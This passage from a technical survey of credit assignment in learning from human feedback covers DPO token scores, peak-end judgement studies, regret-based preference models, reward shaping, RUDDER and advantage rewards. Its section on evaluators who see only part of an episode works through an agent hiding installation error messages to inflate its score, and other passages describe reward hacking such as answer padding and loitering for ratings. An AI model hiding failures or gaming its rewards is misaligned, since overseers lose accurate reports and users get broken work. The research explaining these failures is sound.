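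The records in the table have the same defect as the two operators' records, in which the first choice always predicted the second. Exact totals would be just as useless here, so the defect does not come from using comparisons.

Zhan and colleagues also give a lower bound for evaluators whose scores needn't be sums, showing that the learner's shortfall can't shrink faster than √(C_traj/n) with n comparisons. However, the example in their proof has only two kinds of records, all x or all y, so the per-step and whole-trajectory coefficients are equal and the proof can't show which one matters. The vault is better evidence on this question, because its per-step coverage is excellent and learning is still exponentially hard.

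Zhan and colleagues' own upper bound uses a finer measure of coverage that explains both the failures and the successes. For a candidate reward function r, let D_r(τ, τ′) be its error in predicting the gap between two episodes. The coefficient is

C_r = max over r of E[D_r(τ, τ′)] / √(E_rec[D_r(τ, τ′)²]).

In the numerator, τ comes from the target policy and τ′ from a reference policy. E_rec in the denominator averages over the recorded pairs. Ignoring logarithms and the number of candidates, about C_r²κ²/ε² comparisons are enough, where κ is again 1 divided by the smallest slope. The wrong candidate makes no errors on the recorded pairs in the table, so the denominator is zero and C_r is infinite. For the earlier records of 20 coin tosses with additive rewards, C_r² is at most 10, while the whole-trajectory coefficient is 1,048,576.

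The bound of Jia and colleagues for comparisons is of order

H^1.5 V e^(2V) √(C_step / n),

where V is the largest possible return. The number of comparisons it requires grows with e^(4V), which rises from 55 to 485 million as V goes from 1 to 5. Jia and colleagues call an exponential dependence on V a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley–Terry model, but the size of this factor probably overstates the cost. Measuring a gap of five points to within about one takes only some 150 direct comparisons.

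Ren and Xie's results for comparisons also need only per-step coverage. Chen, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie use coverability to extend their own results to comparisons for learners that explore. Such a learner isn't limited to the records in the table, because it can itself try x, x.

### A whole answer as one action

These theorems have little bearing on text written token by token, where per-step coverage is no better than whole-trajectory coverage. Language model developers commonly treat the prompt as the state and the complete answer as a single action, so the horizon is 1. An evaluator compares two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer one number. Theorists call learning from comparisons of single actions a dueling bandit problem.

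Treating the whole answer as a single action removes credit assignment from the formal problem. The evaluator's judgement no longer has to be a sum over steps, because the reward model takes the entire answer as input and can represent a rule such as "every line of the proof must be correct". There are also no intermediate states, so there are no potentials to leave undetermined. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, the reward still has a free constant for each prompt. This constant doesn't affect which answer is best, but it means that scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

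The difficulty moves into the reward model, which has to infer what people liked about an answer from comparisons of a minute fraction of the possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Suppose that in every recorded pair, people chose the more accurate answer, which was also the longer one. A reward model that scored answers only by length would predict every choice correctly, and a system trained on it could learn to pad its answers. As with the two operators, the records would lack the combinations needed to tell the two explanations apart.

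Even if we treat a language model's whole answer as one action, training still has to distribute one score over many tokens. The REINFORCE update is the same as if each token were a separate action, so it multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor.

### Token scores from comparisons of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It assumes that the trained model should get a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the model before this training. A constant β sets the price of moving away. The best policy under this trade-off makes each answer exp(R/β) times as likely as before, up to a common factor, so that

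R(answer) = β log [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)] + a constant for the prompt.

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant, and developers can then fit the language model π directly to the comparisons.

The right-hand side is also a sum over tokens, so each token gets its own score, β log(π/π_ref). *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) develops this token-level reading, in which the language model implicitly contains a Q-function. If the reward arrives only at the end, a token's score is the change in a value V when the model adds that token. V is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's possible continuations.

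In the two-step task, with β = 1 and a reference model that chooses at random, V is 5.05 at the start, 4.43 after a and 5.43 after b. The scores are:

| a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62 | 0.38 | −1.43 | 0.57 |

Adding the constant 5.05 to the sum for each answer gives all four totals. In every split of these totals, b scores 1 more than a and d scores 2 more than c. So a perfectly trained model assigns the right credit to each choice, even though people compared only complete answers.

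This requires comparisons that determine all the totals. If people compared only b-d with a-c, the gap of 3 could come entirely from the first choice, entirely from the second, or partly from each. The DPO update would raise the log-probabilities of both tokens in the preferred answer with the same weight and lower those of both tokens in the other. *ShiQ* (2025) instead bases language-model training on the Bellman equation, which links each action's value to the value of what follows.

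Token scores may also generalise poorly to new wordings. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one answer changes the implicit score of another. If training changes only the model's final layer, the effect of a token v in the training answer on a token u in the other is proportional to

(e_u − p) · (e_v − q),

multiplied by the similarity of the model's internal representations at the two places. Here p and q list the model's probabilities for the next token at each place, and e_u is a list with 1 for u and 0 for every other token.

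Suppose the model gives the same ten words equal probability in both places. The product is then 0.9 if u and v are the same word and −0.1 if they are different. Training the model to prefer an answer that contains "purchase" would raise the score of "purchase" in a similar answer and slightly lower the score of "buy", even though the words mean the same thing. A separate reward model that computes its score from the internal representation of the whole answer has no such factor in its final layer, so two answers with similar representations get similar scores even if they use different words.

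## Human judges who do not add up the steps

Most of the theorems so far assume that an evaluator's overall judgement is a known function of the values of the steps, usually their sum. Psychologists have tested this assumption by asking people to rate an experience moment by moment and then as a whole. The overall ratings depend very little on how long the experience lasted, which is hard to reconcile with people adding up the moments.

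### Rating the moments, then the whole

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 students short plotless films, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier and a medical one of an amputation. Six pleasant and six unpleasant films came in two versions, one about three times as long as the other, and each student saw one version of each. While watching, the students moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each film, they marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

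Tripling the length of the unpleasant films raised the average discomfort rating only from 55 to 65 out of 100. Even this small rise seems to have happened because the films felt worse from moment to moment as they went on. After Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the most intense moment (the peak) and the last ten seconds (the end), length had almost no correlation with the overall rating (−0.02 for unpleasant films and 0.06 for pleasant ones). The peak and end together correlated with the overall rating at 0.69 for unpleasant films and 0.78 for pleasant ones.

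A rating scale with a fixed maximum can't register a tripling of pleasure, so cases where more pleasure lowered the rating are stronger evidence that people do not add up the moments. Students gave the long film of waves on a beach 45 points and the short one 51, although the average momentary rating stayed positive throughout. However, only 16 students saw each version.

In a second experiment, 96 students ranked the films by how much each would add to a future audience's pleasure or discomfort. They ranked the long unpleasant films as somewhat worse, and this effect was about twice as large among students who knew about the ranking before they watched as among those who ranked from memory. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) later overstated the result in *Back to Bentham?*, where they described the rankings as entirely unaffected by duration.

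Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied pain in 154 patients having a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel) and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The patients' judgements of total pain depended strongly on the worst moment and the last three minutes. The colonoscopy patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds. Their procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13 minutes, but length had a correlation of only 0.03 with the overall rating. The average of the peak and end ratings had a correlation of 0.67. The doctors' ratings of their patients' discomfort followed the same pattern. The doctors were in a position closer to that of someone evaluating a machine, because they had watched the procedure rather than felt it.

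*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier and colleagues, 2003) describes a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before. Kahneman and colleagues report that patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as less unpleasant.

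### Sum, average, or peak and end?

These results count against a sum, but many of them would also fit a judge who takes a plain average. In an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, people read lists of another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and judged how bad the whole episode had been. They judged 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8:

| Discomfort | Sum | Average | Average of peak and end |
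|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 | 5.0 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

Only the sum predicts the wrong order. This is also true for the extra minute of colonoscopy, if it was milder than the average minute. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* found that people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly higher than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added, as an average would also predict.

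Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from this literature. The average of peak and end correlated with overall ratings at 0.58, about as strongly as the plain average did. The effect of duration was close to zero. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped predict people's overall ratings, but the total did not.

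Studies that directly compared the average with the peak and end have produced conflicting results. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a 14-minute virtual-reality film with happy and violent scenes. The students then retold the film and rated each part of it. The average of these ratings predicted the overall rating better than the peak and end did. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, found the opposite among 32 students who spent a few minutes learning words on an app. The students' overall rating correlated at 0.76 with the peak and end of their ratings for individual screens, and at only 0.31 with the average. In both studies, people rated the parts after the episode ended, so their memory of the whole may have influenced those ratings.

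The type of episode probably matters. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes a study in three countries where the time-weighted average over a day best predicted how people rated the day, and they largely ignored its end. Strijbosch and colleagues cite research on holidays in which peak and end predicted people's ratings after three weeks but not after seven weeks. In *Questioning the End Effect*, Tully and Meyvis (2016) reproduced some of the classic findings about endings, but concluded that other processes caused them and that people don't give the end extra weight just because it comes last.

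Learning from a judge who averages the steps is much easier than learning from one who follows a peak-end rule. If every episode has H steps, the average is the sum divided by H, so the theorems about totals still apply after rescaling. Averaging causes problems only when episodes differ in length, because a system can then raise its score by stopping before a step that is good but below its average so far. Peak-end scores are not additive even when all episodes are the same length.

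Xie and Li also observed directly that the effects of separate steps on the overall rating were not additive. They redesigned two screens of the app, one near the end of the task and one at the very end, and gave 56 students one, both or neither of the new designs. Each new design improved the overall rating, but the second added less when the first was already there.

This evidence concerns pleasure, pain and effort, and people may judge a robot's work differently. Someone who inspects folded laundry has good reason to give the end more weight, since the final state is the result. Instructions may also help judges account for duration, as Kahneman and colleagues remark that people readily agree it matters once someone draws their attention to it.

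### What an additive reward model learns from a peak-end judge

Suppose an evaluator watches two episodes of four steps each. The numbers are what the steps are really worth, and the evaluator would agree with them if asked about each step.

| Episode | Step values | Sum | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 6 |
| B | 1, 1, 9, 7 | 18 | 8 |

The evaluator judges by peak and end, and so prefers B. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with these scores, the evaluator picks B 88% of the time. An additive reward model that fits this percentage must assign a higher total reward to two steps of quality 1, one of 9 and one of 7 than to four steps of quality 6. It therefore gives too little reward to steady work, too much to the steps in B, or both.

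Suppose an episode has four steps, each worth either 1 (bad) or 9 (good), and the same evaluator scores all 16 possible episodes. A model that gives each step its own value, fitted by least squares, learns that a good last step adds 4.5 points and a good step anywhere else adds 0.5, although a good step actually adds 8 in any position.

| Step values | True sum | Evaluator's score | Additive model |
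|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 3.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 9 | 12 | 9 | 8.25 |
| 9, 9, 9, 1 | 28 | 5 | 5.25 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | 36 | 9 | 9.75 |

A system trained on this model would give up three good early steps, worth 24 points, for one good last step, worth 8. More data wouldn't help, because the data already includes every possible episode and the scores contain no noise.

A cruder model that gives a good step the same value wherever it occurs, as in the setting of Efroni and colleagues, would do better here. It would learn a value of 1.5 per good step and rank all 16 episodes by their true sums. This works only because good steps are equally common at every position in these records. If one kind of behaviour usually came last, the value the model learned for it would include the evaluator's preference for good endings.

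### Reward models that remember

A reward model can also reproduce the peak-end rule exactly if it tracks the value of the best step so far. Each step earns half of any rise in that running best, and the last step also earns half of its own value. For B, the running best goes 1, 1, 9, 9, so the rewards for the rises are 0.5, 0, 4 and 0, and the last step adds 3.5. The total is 8, which matches the peak-end score. The step rewards again add up to the episode's score, and the state needs only one extra number instead of the entire history.

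Nobody knows in advance what a real evaluator's judgement depends on, so the model has to learn what to remember. Early and colleagues developed such models in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022). Multiple instance learning means learning about single items from labels for whole bags of items. Here each trajectory is a bag, its steps are the items, and the label is the return. A recurrent neural network reads the steps in order and carries a summary forward, so its reward for a step can depend on what happened earlier. It can learn, for example, that reaching a treasure counts only if the system has already picked up the key. The labels in the experiments came from programmed rules, so the results show that the networks can recover this kind of dependence but not that human judgements have it.

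Memory makes the model match the evaluator more closely, which isn't always an improvement. A system trained on a perfect model of the peak-end judge would choose B over A. That is correct if the evaluator really wants exciting episodes with good endings, but if the overall score is a poor summary of what the evaluator cares about, the system has learned the score's flaws too.

### Judging decisions instead of results

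Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model on the assumption that people compare clips by the sum of the rewards in them, known as the partial return. But people may also consider where a clip ends. Suppose a robot has to reach a door and loses one point per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so under this assumption people would choose each clip half of the time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a similar pair, also with returns of −2, and predicts that most readers will prefer one of the two.

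Knox and colleagues proposed a model based on regret in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). Regret here belongs to single actions, unlike the regret of a whole learning process in earlier sections. It is the amount by which an action falls short of the best one available:

regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a).

V*(s) is the highest average return the system can still get from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the average return if it takes action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and the model predicts that

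P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = μ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Each step towards the door has a regret of 0. Each step away has a regret of 2, because the robot loses one point on that step and another on the step needed to make up for it. The clips therefore differ by 4 in regret, and the regret model predicts that people choose the first one 98% of the time.

The two models also make different predictions when luck affects the outcome. Suppose a system can take 6 points for certain or gamble on an even chance of 10 or 0. The gamble is worth 5 on average, 1 less than the safe choice, so it has a regret of 1 even when it yields 10. Someone who compares results would choose a clip of a winning gamble over a clip of the safe choice 98% of the time, while someone who compares decisions would choose the safe clip 73% of the time.

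Knox and colleagues tested both models on people's choices between short clips from a simple grid-based delivery game. The regret model described the choices better, and the reward functions fitted with it led to better policies. The change in state value over a clip also contained information about people's preferences that the partial return did not. They left applying the regret model with deep neural networks to later work.

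Much of the disagreement disappears for complete episodes. If all episodes start in the same state and chance doesn't affect the result, an episode's regret is the best possible return minus its own return. In the two-step example, a-c has a regret of 3, a-d of 1, b-c of 2 and b-d of 0. These regrets differ by the same amounts as the totals. So the choice of model matters mainly for short clips and for tasks where chance affects the result.

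Using the wrong model isn't always harmful either. If people choose by regret but the learner assumes partial return, the "rewards" it learns are negative regrets, which are 0 for the best action in each state and below 0 for every other. In the two-step example these are −1 for a, 0 for b, −2 for c and 0 for d, so a system that maximises their sum still picks b and d. But comparisons of equally long clips again leave open a constant added to every step's value. If that constant raises the learned values for the best actions above 0, the system may get a higher total by never finishing.

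According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), partial return remains popular, despite fitting people less well, because learning a reward function with it is simpler and a lot of research builds on it. With regret, the learner must recompute the best behaviour each time it revises its reward estimate, though some newer methods avoid this by learning a policy directly. The paper also tries the reverse approach of getting people to follow the model, for example by training them or showing them the quantities it uses.

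### Judges who see only part of an episode

An evaluator who combines the steps perfectly can still misjudge an episode if they can't see part of it. Lang and colleagues analysed this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their running example, an agent installs software by typing commands, and the evaluator sees only a log of the output. The agent can add an instruction to hide error messages, so the log may show no errors even when the installation fails.

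The evaluator sees a log and scores the episode by the return they would expect given that log. Write J for a policy's true average return and J_obs for the average score it gets from the evaluator. The evaluator overrates some episodes and underrates others. If E⁺ is the average amount of overrating and E⁻ the average amount of underrating, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure, neither of which requires intent, by comparing a policy with a reference policy such as the truly best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its J_obs and E⁺ are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its E⁻ and J are both lower, because it sacrifices real value to correct the evaluator's low opinion.

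Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 points, a visible failure 0 and a hidden failure −1, since the user will take longer to find it. The evaluator thinks a clean log is 80% likely to mean success, so it gives a clean log 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.6 points. The agent can also prove a success with a detailed report, but the user loses one point by reading it.

| Policy | J | J_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
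|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hides errors | 2.5 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Leaves errors visible, proves successes | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving errors visible without writing reports is the best policy, but it gets the lowest score. Hiding errors is deceptive inflation, and proving every success is overjustification. These are the only two ways a worse policy can score higher than the best one. If its J is lower but its J_obs is higher, its E⁺ − E⁻ must also be higher, so it must have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. Lang and colleagues prove a theorem along these lines about the policies that standard RLHF favours when evaluators see only part of what happens.

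Training would still favour hiding errors even if the evaluator were more suspicious. Suppose the evaluator learns that the agent hides its errors and correctly lowers its probability that a clean log means success to 50%. A clean log then gets 2.5 points, which is the true average for the policy that hides errors. But the policy that leaves errors visible drops to an average of 1.25, because the evaluator distrusts its clean logs too.

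The developer might instead account for what the evaluator can see and believes. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the return of every episode up to a constant, but that in other cases no amount of feedback is enough. In the example, with visible failures fixed at 0, the score of 4.6 for a clean log tells the developer only that

0.8 × (value of success) + 0.2 × (value of a hidden failure) = 4.6.

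Values of 6 and −1 solve this equation, and so do 5 and 3. Under the second pair, hiding an error is better than showing it, so the developer can't even tell which policy is best.

Additivity can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the agent sometimes writes a report after a visible failure, and the evaluator scores this −1 instead of 0. Reading a report therefore lowers the score by one point. A proven success scores 5, so success without a report must be worth 6, and the equation then gives −1 for a hidden failure. This assumes that reading a report lowers the score by the same amount after a success as after a failure, and that the developer is right about the evaluator's 80%.

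### Mistakes in judging single steps

Asking judges to score every step avoids the peak-end problem, but a step's value may become clear only later, as with the espresso robot's bad grasp. A chess player who gives up the queen may have blundered or may be about to win, and a judge who scores the move when it happens has to predict which.

Errors in step scores also add up. Random errors partly cancel, but if the judge is too generous by half a point at each of 20 steps, the total is 10 points too high. A two-point error in an overall judgement stays at two points however many steps there are.

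A subtler problem arises if the judge rates how well things are going instead of what the step contributed. Suppose the judge gives the robot 9 out of 10 whenever it is next to the door. If the learner adds up the scores, it can earn another 90 points by standing there for ten more steps, while going through the door ends the episode. The usual fix is to reward the change from one rating to the next. The intermediate ratings then cancel, like the potentials of Skalse and colleagues, and the total for an episode is the last rating minus the first.

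## Turning a final score into step rewards

A developer who has only a final score can still reward the learner along the way. The oldest method adds hand-made bonuses, which can go wrong in the same way as the ratings for the robot that stands next to the door. Later methods compute the step rewards from the final scores.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because part of every lap led towards the goal and earned a reward.

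Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a small numerical example. Suppose the bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the last. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the developer adds 3 points for every move forward between positions. Riding forward one position now earns 2 points and riding back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. The bicycle therefore earns more the longer it delays reaching the goal.

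The practice of adding such rewards is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of it that is always safe. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential from the opening section, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, by which the learner multiplies a reward for every step of delay. If γ = 1, later rewards count in full.

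Klassen sets the potentials of the four positions to 0, 3, 6 and 9, and that of the goal to 9. With γ = 1, a move forward still gains 3 points, but a move back now loses 3. The totals are:

| Route | Original reward | Bonus for moving forward | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour forward and back | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten such detours | 77 | 116 | 86 |

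On the straight route, the added rewards are

(3 − 0) + (6 − 3) + (9 − 6) + (9 − 9) = 9.

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the last potential minus the first. A closed loop ends where it began, so it gains nothing. Every route to the goal gains the same 9 points, so the ranking of routes doesn't change.

With a discount, the terms cancel after the learner applies it. If γ = 0.9 and the goal has a potential of 0, the four additions are 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and −9. Discounted, they sum to 2.70 + 2.16 + 1.70 − 6.56 = 0, which is minus the potential of the starting position. The usual rule is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode can end. Otherwise, if a ditch also ended the episode and had a higher potential than the goal, the learner would get extra points for falling into it.

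Ng and colleagues proved that the added rewards don't change which policies are optimal. In any state s, the addition lowers the long-run value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the developer knows more about the environment. Skalse and colleagues later identified all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

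None of this shows how fast the learner will improve. The ideal potential would be the best return still available from each state, which is 97, 98, 99 and 100 for the four positions. Every move towards the goal would then earn 0 and every move back −2, so the learner could judge each move at once. But a developer who already knew these values would not need to train the learner. For a grid where four moves in five succeed, Ng and colleagues used a rough estimate instead, the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

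Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these added rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its first estimates of the actions' values. A potential is therefore a first guess that experience can correct, and it speeds up or slows down learning depending on how good it is. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the gain in speed by a "reward horizon", which is roughly how many steps ahead a learner must look to tell good actions from bad ones by their rewards.

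### Paying for changes in a prediction

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina and others, 2018) replaces the hand-made guess with a learned one. A recurrent neural network learns to predict an episode's final return from what has happened so far. The reward for each step is the change in the prediction that step produces.

Suppose a robot makes espresso in four steps and scores 1 for a good cup and 0 for anything else. From past episodes, the network has learned to predict the following:

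| | Start | Grasp | Insert | Brew | Serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, good episode | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Step reward | | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Prediction, bad episode | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Step reward | | −0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the bad episode, the robot grasped the portafilter crookedly, and that step gets most of the blame, although the evaluator saw only that there was no coffee. In both episodes, the step rewards add up to the final score minus 0.60, so every policy's average return falls by the same amount.

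This is potential-based shaping in which the state includes the whole episode so far and the potential is the predicted return. If the last change uses the actual score instead of a prediction, as in the table, errors in the earlier predictions cancel out of the total, but credit can still go to the wrong step because of them.

In the example from the section on recorded episodes, the two operators only ever did a then c or b then d. A network trained on equal numbers of their episodes predicts a score of 4.5 at the start, 3 after a and 6 after b. Choosing b therefore earns 1.5, choosing a earns −1.5, and the second choice earns nothing, although d is worth 2 more than c. If the learner then tries a followed by d, the actual score of 5 gives d a reward of 5 − 3 = 2, and this corrects the mistake only because the learner tried a new combination.

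A 2018 experiment on an artificial task varied the delay before the reward and measured learning time over 100 trials. It compared RUDDER with Monte Carlo learning, which averages the returns of complete episodes, and with Q-learning, which passes values back from each step to the one before it. At a delay of 10, Monte Carlo took about 3 times as long as RUDDER and Q-learning 19 times as long. At a delay of 35, Monte Carlo took 13 times as long and Q-learning 100 times as long, while RUDDER's time had hardly changed. The times varied enormously between trials, particularly for Monte Carlo, but the trend is clear. This is evidence about long delays in a simple task, and language-model training today uses neither baseline.

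Later methods simplified the procedure. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) reviews several of them. One skips predicting partial episodes and fits step rewards to the totals by least squares, as Efroni and colleagues did for small environments. Another, IRCR, spreads each return evenly over its steps. In the two-step task with random choices, this even split gives average rewards of 2 for a, 2.5 for b, 1.75 for c and 2.75 for d. The differences have the correct sign but are half their true size.

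Even spreading needs no fitted model, but it fails when certain choices tend to occur in the same episodes. If nearly all recorded episodes with a also contained d, and nearly all those with b contained c, a would look better than b. RRD lies between even spreading and least squares. It fits the return using the rewards of a random sample of steps from each episode. If the sample includes every step, RRD is the same as least squares, and if it includes only one, RRD is close to even spreading. Small samples take less computation but give noisier estimates.

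### Advantages as step rewards

A developer who can restart a task from the middle can run new attempts instead of relying on old records. After each step, some policy μ can finish the task from that point many times, and its average score shows how promising the position is. This is easy for text, because a language model can continue from any unfinished answer.

Jia and colleagues analysed two ways to turn such scores into step rewards. The Q-function, Q^μ(s, a), is the average return from taking action a in state s and then following μ. The value V^μ(s) is the average return when μ also chooses the action in s. The advantage is the difference,

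A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s).

It measures how much better or worse the action is than what μ would have done. Jia and colleagues prove that if a learner receives advantages as its step rewards, any policy π earns on average

J(π) − J(μ),

where J is the true average return. Since J(μ) is the same for every π, the policy that earns the most in advantages is also the best policy for the original task. This is true for any μ, however bad.

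The result is closely related to the theorem of 1999. With γ = 1, the advantage equals

average of [r + V^μ(s′) − V^μ(s)],

where r is the original reward and the average is over the states s′ that can follow. This is the reward that Ng and colleagues would give if the potential were V^μ, averaged over chance events. Unlike a change in RUDDER's prediction, it doesn't reward an action for good luck in what happens immediately afterwards.

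The Q-function gives no such guarantee. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, a learner first goes left or right, which earns nothing, and then makes a good or bad choice. On the left, the good choice earns 1 and the bad one earns 0. On the right, the good choice earns 2/3 and the bad one earns 1/2. The policy μ goes left, and would make the bad choice on either side.

| Plan | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
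|---|---|---|---|
| Left, good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, good | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 |
| Right, bad | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

A learner that adds up Q-values goes right and loses 1/3. The Q-value for going right already includes the 1/2 that μ would earn next, so adding the second Q-value counts the second reward again. The robot next to the door earned its high ratings repeatedly in the same way. Jia and colleagues conclude that using approximate Q-values as rewards, which is common in language-model training, is theoretically incorrect. The error comes from adding up Q-values, though. For comparing possible next steps from the same position, Q-values and advantages give the same ranking.

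Even correct advantages can mislead a learner that looks only one step ahead. In the example, going right has an advantage of 1/2, while going left has an advantage of 0 because μ would not make the good choice available there. The learner discovers that left is better only when it also counts the advantage of 1 for that later choice.

The guarantee is also sensitive to errors. Suppose the estimated advantages have a root-mean-square error of ε over some distribution of states and actions. The resulting policy can then fall short of the best by up to

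2H√C × ε,

plus any error in the optimisation, where C measures how well that distribution covers everything any policy might do. With 20 steps, C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.8, which says very little when returns lie between 0 and 1. Estimating a single success rate near 50% with a standard error of 0.01 already takes 2,500 continuations, although a fitted model can pool data from similar states. For text written token by token, C is again enormous.

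### Choosing who finishes the task

Any μ preserves the best policy, but some give much more useful step rewards than others. Suppose the learner sets the vault's first switch and μ sets the rest. If μ sets them at random, getting the first switch right makes almost no difference to the chance of success. If μ is the forgetful owner, who gets 95% of switches right, getting the first switch right raises the chance from 0 to 38%. If μ is an owner who corrects every switch, including the first, the vault opens whether or not the learner gets the first switch right, so the difference is 0.

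*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) calls the policy that finishes the task a prover and argues that it should differ from the model being trained. Each step's reward is how much it changes the prover's chance of reaching a correct answer. Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict this change and used them to guide a search for solutions to reasoning problems. The search was over 8% more accurate than one guided by a model that judges only final answers, and it used computing power 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. In the vault, a useful prover must already get most of the switches right. Good step rewards of this kind may therefore depend on knowledge that isn't in the learner's own final scores.

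### Splitting the score of a reward model

In RLHF, the final score usually comes from a reward model that has processed the complete answer. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan and others, 2024) introduces attention-based credit (ABC), which divides this score among the tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which set how much the network draws on each token. If an answer of three tokens scores 2 and the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the tokens get 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Most earlier methods, including RUDDER, train an extra model to divide the score, whereas ABC uses weights that the reward model has already computed.

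Without a discount, any division of an answer's score whose parts add up to that score leaves every policy's average return unchanged. So a poor division may slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best. Attention weights show how much the reward model used each part of an answer, but not whether that part raised or lowered the score. Since the weights are never negative, dividing a score of −1 in proportion to them gives a negative reward to the answer's best sentence as well as its worst.

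*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) makes a similar distinction for robots and other agents that learn from comparisons. It treats a step as important if a model that predicts future states gives it a large attention weight. Importance isn't the same as value, so the method uses these weights only as guidance. The reward model must still predict people's choices, and a second term in its training objective encourages it to divide the return among steps according to their importance.

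*RED* (2024) also divides a reward model's score among tokens. Its experiments covered question answering, summarisation, and making answers more helpful and less harmful, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It compares the method with ABC and with ordinary training on one score per answer, and reports consistent improvements over ordinary training. One of its two main measures was the average reward-model score on test questions. A higher average shows that the system got better at producing answers the reward model scores highly, but people may not prefer those answers.

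### Step rewards that don't add up to the score

Several methods from 2026 give up exact division of the final score for richer step rewards. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment earns 0.1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1, on top of 1 point for completing the task. An agent that assessed its progress positively at each of 20 steps and then failed would earn 2 points, more than the 1.5 it would earn by succeeding in five steps with all positive assessments.

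The researchers point out that these rewards aren't potential-based and could lead the agent away from the real task. They therefore introduce the rewards only after 40 training steps, once the assessments have had time to improve, and phase them out before training ends at step 80. The final stage optimises the real objective, but the agent may still keep some habits it picked up earlier.

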